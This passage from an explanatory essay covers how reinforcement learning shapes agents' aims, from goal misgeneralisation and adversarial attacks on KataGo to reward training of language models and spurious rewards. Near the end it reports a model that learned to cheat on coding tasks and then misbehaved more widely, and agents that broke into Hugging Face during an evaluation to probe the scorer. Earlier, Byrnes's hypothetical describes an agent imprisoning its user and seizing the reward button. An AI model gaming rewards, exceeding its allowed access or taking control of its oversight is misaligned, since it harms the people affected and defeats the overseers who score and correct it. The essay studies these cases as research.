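If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88% of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

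These preferences depended on the agents' whole training history. After retraining, agents still valued features of their first target, even if the new target didn't have them. When the targets shared a feature, such as colour, agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new target's other feature much less. Reversing the order of training could change these preferences significantly.

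In one test, shape usually mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In both cases, the training reward was equally consistent with either feature. Details of the network and the images presumably determined which one the agent came to value, so knowing the reward wouldn't have been enough to predict the aim.

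### Go programs that lose to weak players

A program that keeps the right aim can still fail in unfamiliar situations. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies.

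Training the opponent took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The opponent won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

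KataGo badly needs to save the ring, but it doesn't form that sub-goal because it wrongly estimates that the ring is safe. Nothing suggests that it has stopped trying to win, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original opponent then won none of its 50 games against a network from 2023, even though KataGo was using little search. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network with much more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from the developers and two defences of their own. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. These were some of the results:

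| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | A new trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

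Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer, a quite different type, didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn to judge such rings. Their results don't show whether networks trained since May 2024 could withstand a new attacker.

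A lack of coverage in training can't fully explain the losses. Copies of KataGo seldom build these rings, so training seldom corrects the program's estimates for them, but the defended programs did practise against rings and still lost to slightly different ones. People find the variants no harder than the original, and it's easy to teach a novice how to defend. In Go, a group dies when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, whatever its shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that usually agrees with this rule but fails for some large rings.

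That is a gap in its understanding, though the test was harsh, because the opponent could practise against a frozen copy of the program. Nobody can prepare for a human champion that way. Programs also do well against strong people who haven't studied them like this. ELF OpenGo, another program trained by self-play, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions. The XLand agents similarly coped with many games kept out of their training. Self-play can therefore produce skills that work against unfamiliar opponents. But professionals try to play good moves, which probably keeps the game close to positions the program knows, and an opponent willing to play bad moves can lead it into unfamiliar ones.

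### Capable aims and intended aims

The key collector is evidence that general rewards lead agents to form sub-goals and pursue them capably, but it is also evidence against the claim that those sub-goals will be the ones the designers wanted. It moves through new mazes well, but it does so to reach keys that the designers don't want it to collect. People often confuse these two claims about general rewards.

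Greater ability doesn't necessarily make an agent's learned aims hold up outside training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. If that estimate is systematically wrong, a better model of the world could make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

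Steven Byrnes made this distinction central to his 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton's era-of-experience programme. Like them, he expects future advances to make reinforcement learning much more powerful than in today's systems. But he objects that their plan doesn't solve the problem of what the resulting agents would want.

In Byrnes's example, an agent whose reward depends on its user's fitness imprisons the user and forces them to exercise constantly on pain of death. If the reward stays high, the designers specified the wrong reward, and the agent hasn't misgeneralised. If the reward falls, the agent will learn that imprisoning people lowers its reward and let the user go. Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem, in which the reward would have been right but the agent's past experience left it with the wrong aim.

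Silver and Sutton's plan includes a safeguard, since the user's feedback would adjust the reward. Byrnes accepts that finding and correcting bad behaviour will work for a while, and he expects it to fix much of the dishonesty of current language models. But he doesn't think an agent's usefulness shows that its aims are acceptable. He compares this to slavery, which was profitable for slave owners even when the people they enslaved would have killed them given the chance. A reward button that the user controls also works only until the agent can take control of it.

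One reader replied that developers might solve this problem in the course of making agents more capable. An agent that games its reward will write papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes its tests but doesn't work, so developers would have to learn to specify rewards properly before they could build anything extremely capable. The same methods might help them specify good aims. The reader argued that AlphaZero avoided the difficulty because the rules of board games leave almost no room for cheating.

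Byrnes answered that people could wait to give the reward until they were sure that the paper or the code worked. Rewards would then be rare, but he thinks any agent with general intelligence will need to be able to learn from rare rewards anyway. The reader objected that this much human checking would be slow and expensive, and that it couldn't take an agent far beyond what experts can judge. Both points seem reasonable, but where people can check the results, Byrnes's answer is enough to show that an agent could become capable without having good aims, because a reward for working code depends on whether the code works, not on why the agent wrote it.

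Silver and Sutton's agents would also learn throughout their lives, unlike the agents in CoinRun, so they could discover that an old aim no longer earned reward. Shah and colleagues tested a similar agent, which never stopped learning and earned rewards by chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent became more skilful, it cleared almost the whole forest, then earned hardly any reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees alone. The forest recovered only because a new tree could occasionally appear on bare ground. When the researchers removed that possibility, the agent cut down every tree and none grew back.

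## What does reward add when the agent starts from human knowledge?

The agent that cleared its forest could learn about trees only from its own rewards, whereas a language model trains on many accounts of deforestation and overfishing before it receives any reward.

Developers build today's strongest agents by first training a network to predict human writing, which they call pretraining, and then training it further with simple rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer or for code that passes its tests. If the finished agent breaks a problem into sensible steps, it may have learned the steps from the reward or from written accounts of how people solved similar problems.

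### AlphaStar and its human replays

The same question arose earlier with AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices for each action. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

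Starting from human knowledge is useful because an agent that starts from nothing may never find some good strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it can't yet use them well. It is very unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and fly them effectively, so it will probably stick to ground units.

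The recorded games also influenced the later training. Agents received a penalty when their choices moved away from those of the imitating network, and they sometimes received extra reward for following the build order or mix of units from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data mattered, in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races:

| Training | Elo rating |
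|---|---|
| Reward, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent is rated 418, so the agent without human data was worse than a very weak program. When the agent made no further use of the human games after imitation, reward training added only 84 points, which normally means winning about 62% of games against the imitation-only agent. With all the uses of human data, the lead grew to 604 points, which normally means winning about 97%.

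Reward clearly added a lot in the full system. On the public online ladder, the imitating agents ranked above 84% of human players and the final agents above 99.8%. But if a final agent builds aircraft at the right moment, it may be using a human strategy that it received extra reward for following.

The test doesn't prove that learning from scratch is impossible. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, while the full training took about 190 billion steps per agent (44 days at about 50,000 steps a second). AlphaZero learned without human games, though it had the rules and a search procedure. Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to do without human data, will face the same obstacle.

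### Learning from checkable answers

Language models now learn in a similar way on questions whose answers a program can check. A common method works like this:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at a question. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code against tests, and scores the attempt 1 or 0.
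3. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. Training makes every token in the above-average attempts more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely. A rule called clipping limits how far one update can push a token's probability.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage:

A = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

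Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. If a correct attempt contains a pointless detour, training strengthens the detour too, and it weakens any good first step in a failed attempt. Over many attempts, steps that help should appear more often in the correct ones, so training should strengthen them on balance. This is another way for training to favour a step that earns no direct reward, and it doesn't require a value function.

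If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in a million tries, only about one group in 62,500 will contain a success. Pretraining makes the method practical because it makes chance successes much more common.

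### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this method to a pretrained model, with 16 attempts per question. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The model earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between tags before the answer, but the reward did not specify what the reasoning should contain.

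The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation, continued for a few lines, then stopped and went back over the steps.

Checking a line of working earns no reward by itself, so it looks like a sub-goal that a very simple reward produced. That description belongs on the first of the three levels, because it is about what the model writes. The model may already have learned to check its working from human text, since people often correct themselves in writing. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions and a reliable checker can bring out.

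The reward left other abilities much less developed. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it scored 46.6% on an instruction-following test. The final DeepSeek-R1, which also trained on selected examples and on rewards based on human preferences, scored 83.3%.

### What the base model can do with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training lets a model solve problems that the pretrained, or base, model couldn't. They gave both models k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. An invented example with two problems shows why k matters:

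| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average solved, 1 attempt | Average solved, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on A, but it has lost the approach that occasionally solved B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the trained one. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote.

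Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest arithmetic problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely in coding, where a program has to pass all its tests.

But finding a solution once in 128 tries is not much use to an agent that can't tell which try was right, or that has to act in the world and can't start again. Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps, even if the base model could already do each one. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time.

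Some studies of longer training report abilities that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. This is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues found. A model can't learn from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may improve it enough to sometimes solve the harder one and earn a reward. Yue and colleagues also think longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more than the methods they tested.

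### Rewards given at random

A stranger result came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward, including one that gave each attempt a 1 or a 0 by the equivalent of a coin toss. The model's initial score on the MATH-500 benchmark was 49.4%, and these were the gains:

| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
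|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must have been able to do much better from the start. The other model families tested, Llama and OLMo, generally gained little from such rewards or got worse.

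Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random or wrong rewards, it used code in about 90% of its answers or more. If both accuracies stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% would raise the score by only about 8 points, so the increased use of code can't fully explain the improvement.

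Researchers still disagree about the rest. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping. With a limit of 20%, for example, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.12, but a token at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because no probability can exceed 1. Over many random updates, clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and points to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded at random.

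Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Qwen, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. On the AIME 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

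The initial score may also have understated the model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models score much lower when prompted in the official chat format, so some of the gain may come from learning to handle the format.

The latest experiments suggest that memorised answers aren't the whole story. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of an OLMo model from different points in its pretraining. They compared a version from the end of the main stage with one that had seen a little more text, including material selected for tasks like these. Both trained on exactly the same attempts with the same random rewards, 16 times each:

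| Attempts written by | Version trained | Initial score | Best final score | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the gain depended partly on the model. It also depended on the instructions. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

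The averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards do than the best scores, and they are much smaller. The rewards contained no information about correct answers, but someone who picks the best of 16 or 32 runs by test score is using such information. This selection may also partly explain why Mao and colleagues found large gains in an OLMo model when Shao and colleagues did not.

A higher score after reward training is therefore poor evidence that the reward taught the model anything. Researchers need to run the same training with random rewards, in more than one model family. These experiments used small models and 300 to 500 training steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so they can't show what longer training adds.

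### Sub-goals learned before any reward

Pretraining can also supply sub-goals directly. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on records of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order. One set of experts moved around a grid and another controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The networks learned to predict what the experts would do and see next. The records contained no rewards or goal labels.

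Probes could nevertheless read from the grid network's activations which place the expert was heading for. The researchers then trained a small controller for each destination, which altered the activations in the middle of the network:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of activations and U is the controller's table of weights. Switching on the controller for blue, for example, made the network head for blue. When the researchers switched controllers on in the right order, the networks completed longer routes than any in the training records, with the sub-goals in new orders. These sub-goals therefore reach the third level, and the networks had learned them without any reward.

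Next, the researchers trained another network to find such controllers without labels. It learned to keep using one controller and switch to another almost exactly when the expert changed destination. The researchers could then use reinforcement learning to choose among controllers instead of single movements, with one reward at the end of a complete route.

Choosing destinations instead of individual movements makes the search much smaller. With eight possible destinations, a four-stop route has only 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences, far fewer than the number of possible movement sequences. The pretrained network completed a new route by chance about once in a million attempts, and standard reward training on its movements failed. Reward training on the controllers reached a high success rate, but training the controllers and the original network together from scratch failed, which suggests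 that the sub-goals came from the earlier prediction training.

In these experiments, agents learned to pursue sub-goals by imitating experts, then learned from reward what order to pursue them in. But the experts had been pursuing exactly the sub-goals that the new tasks needed, and the tasks were small and regular. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the large advantage may not carry over to realistic problems. A language model's training text contains far more kinds of sub-goal, but nobody has chosen them to fit the next task. Having the right information may also not be enough. In *Represented but Not Used*, probes often pointed to a better action than the one the model took. Reward might then help mostly by teaching a model to act on what it already represents.

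### Paying for the steps in a search

Developers can also test how much difference it makes to reward intermediate steps. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. For one question, the agent has to find the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174, so it must identify the king, then his father, then the dynasty.

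An agent rewarded only for its final answers averaged 51.25 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. When each search also earned credit for finding new evidence, the average rose to 54.34. The credit helped more when it applied only to the search that found the evidence than when it counted towards the reward for the whole attempt.

Rewarding only the answers was therefore enough to produce a fairly capable agent, and rewarding the steps as well improved it modestly. The improved agent found more of the evidence but seemed no better at using it. Neither agent had to discover that looking up a king's father might be useful, because both started from a model with extensive knowledge of how people answer questions.

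### When learned cheating spreads

Starting from human knowledge can also change how widely a narrow reward affects an agent's behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. One plausible explanation is that human writing connects cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, so training that strengthens one may strengthen the rest. The agent that collected useless keys had no such associations, and its mistaken aim affected only what it did in its mazes.

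In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Games without instructions

Most tests of language models come with a stated task. The games in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and which intermediate steps help, and people can solve every game.

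According to the foundation, the best AI score at the release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Gains this large in six months on a test of finding goals in context make it hard to argue that such agents can only pursue aims that somebody has spelled out.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. The 37-point gap shows how much an agent's apparent ability to find goals can depend on the software around it.

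Neither score separates the effect of pretraining from that of reward training. A model trained on human text already knows a lot about games, such as that keys open doors and that a new screen usually means progress. It may also have been trained with rewards on many other interactive tasks. To find out how much the rewards contributed, researchers could use the same harness to test a model before and after reward training. They could also include games that break the usual conventions, such as one in which picking up the key makes the level impossible to win.
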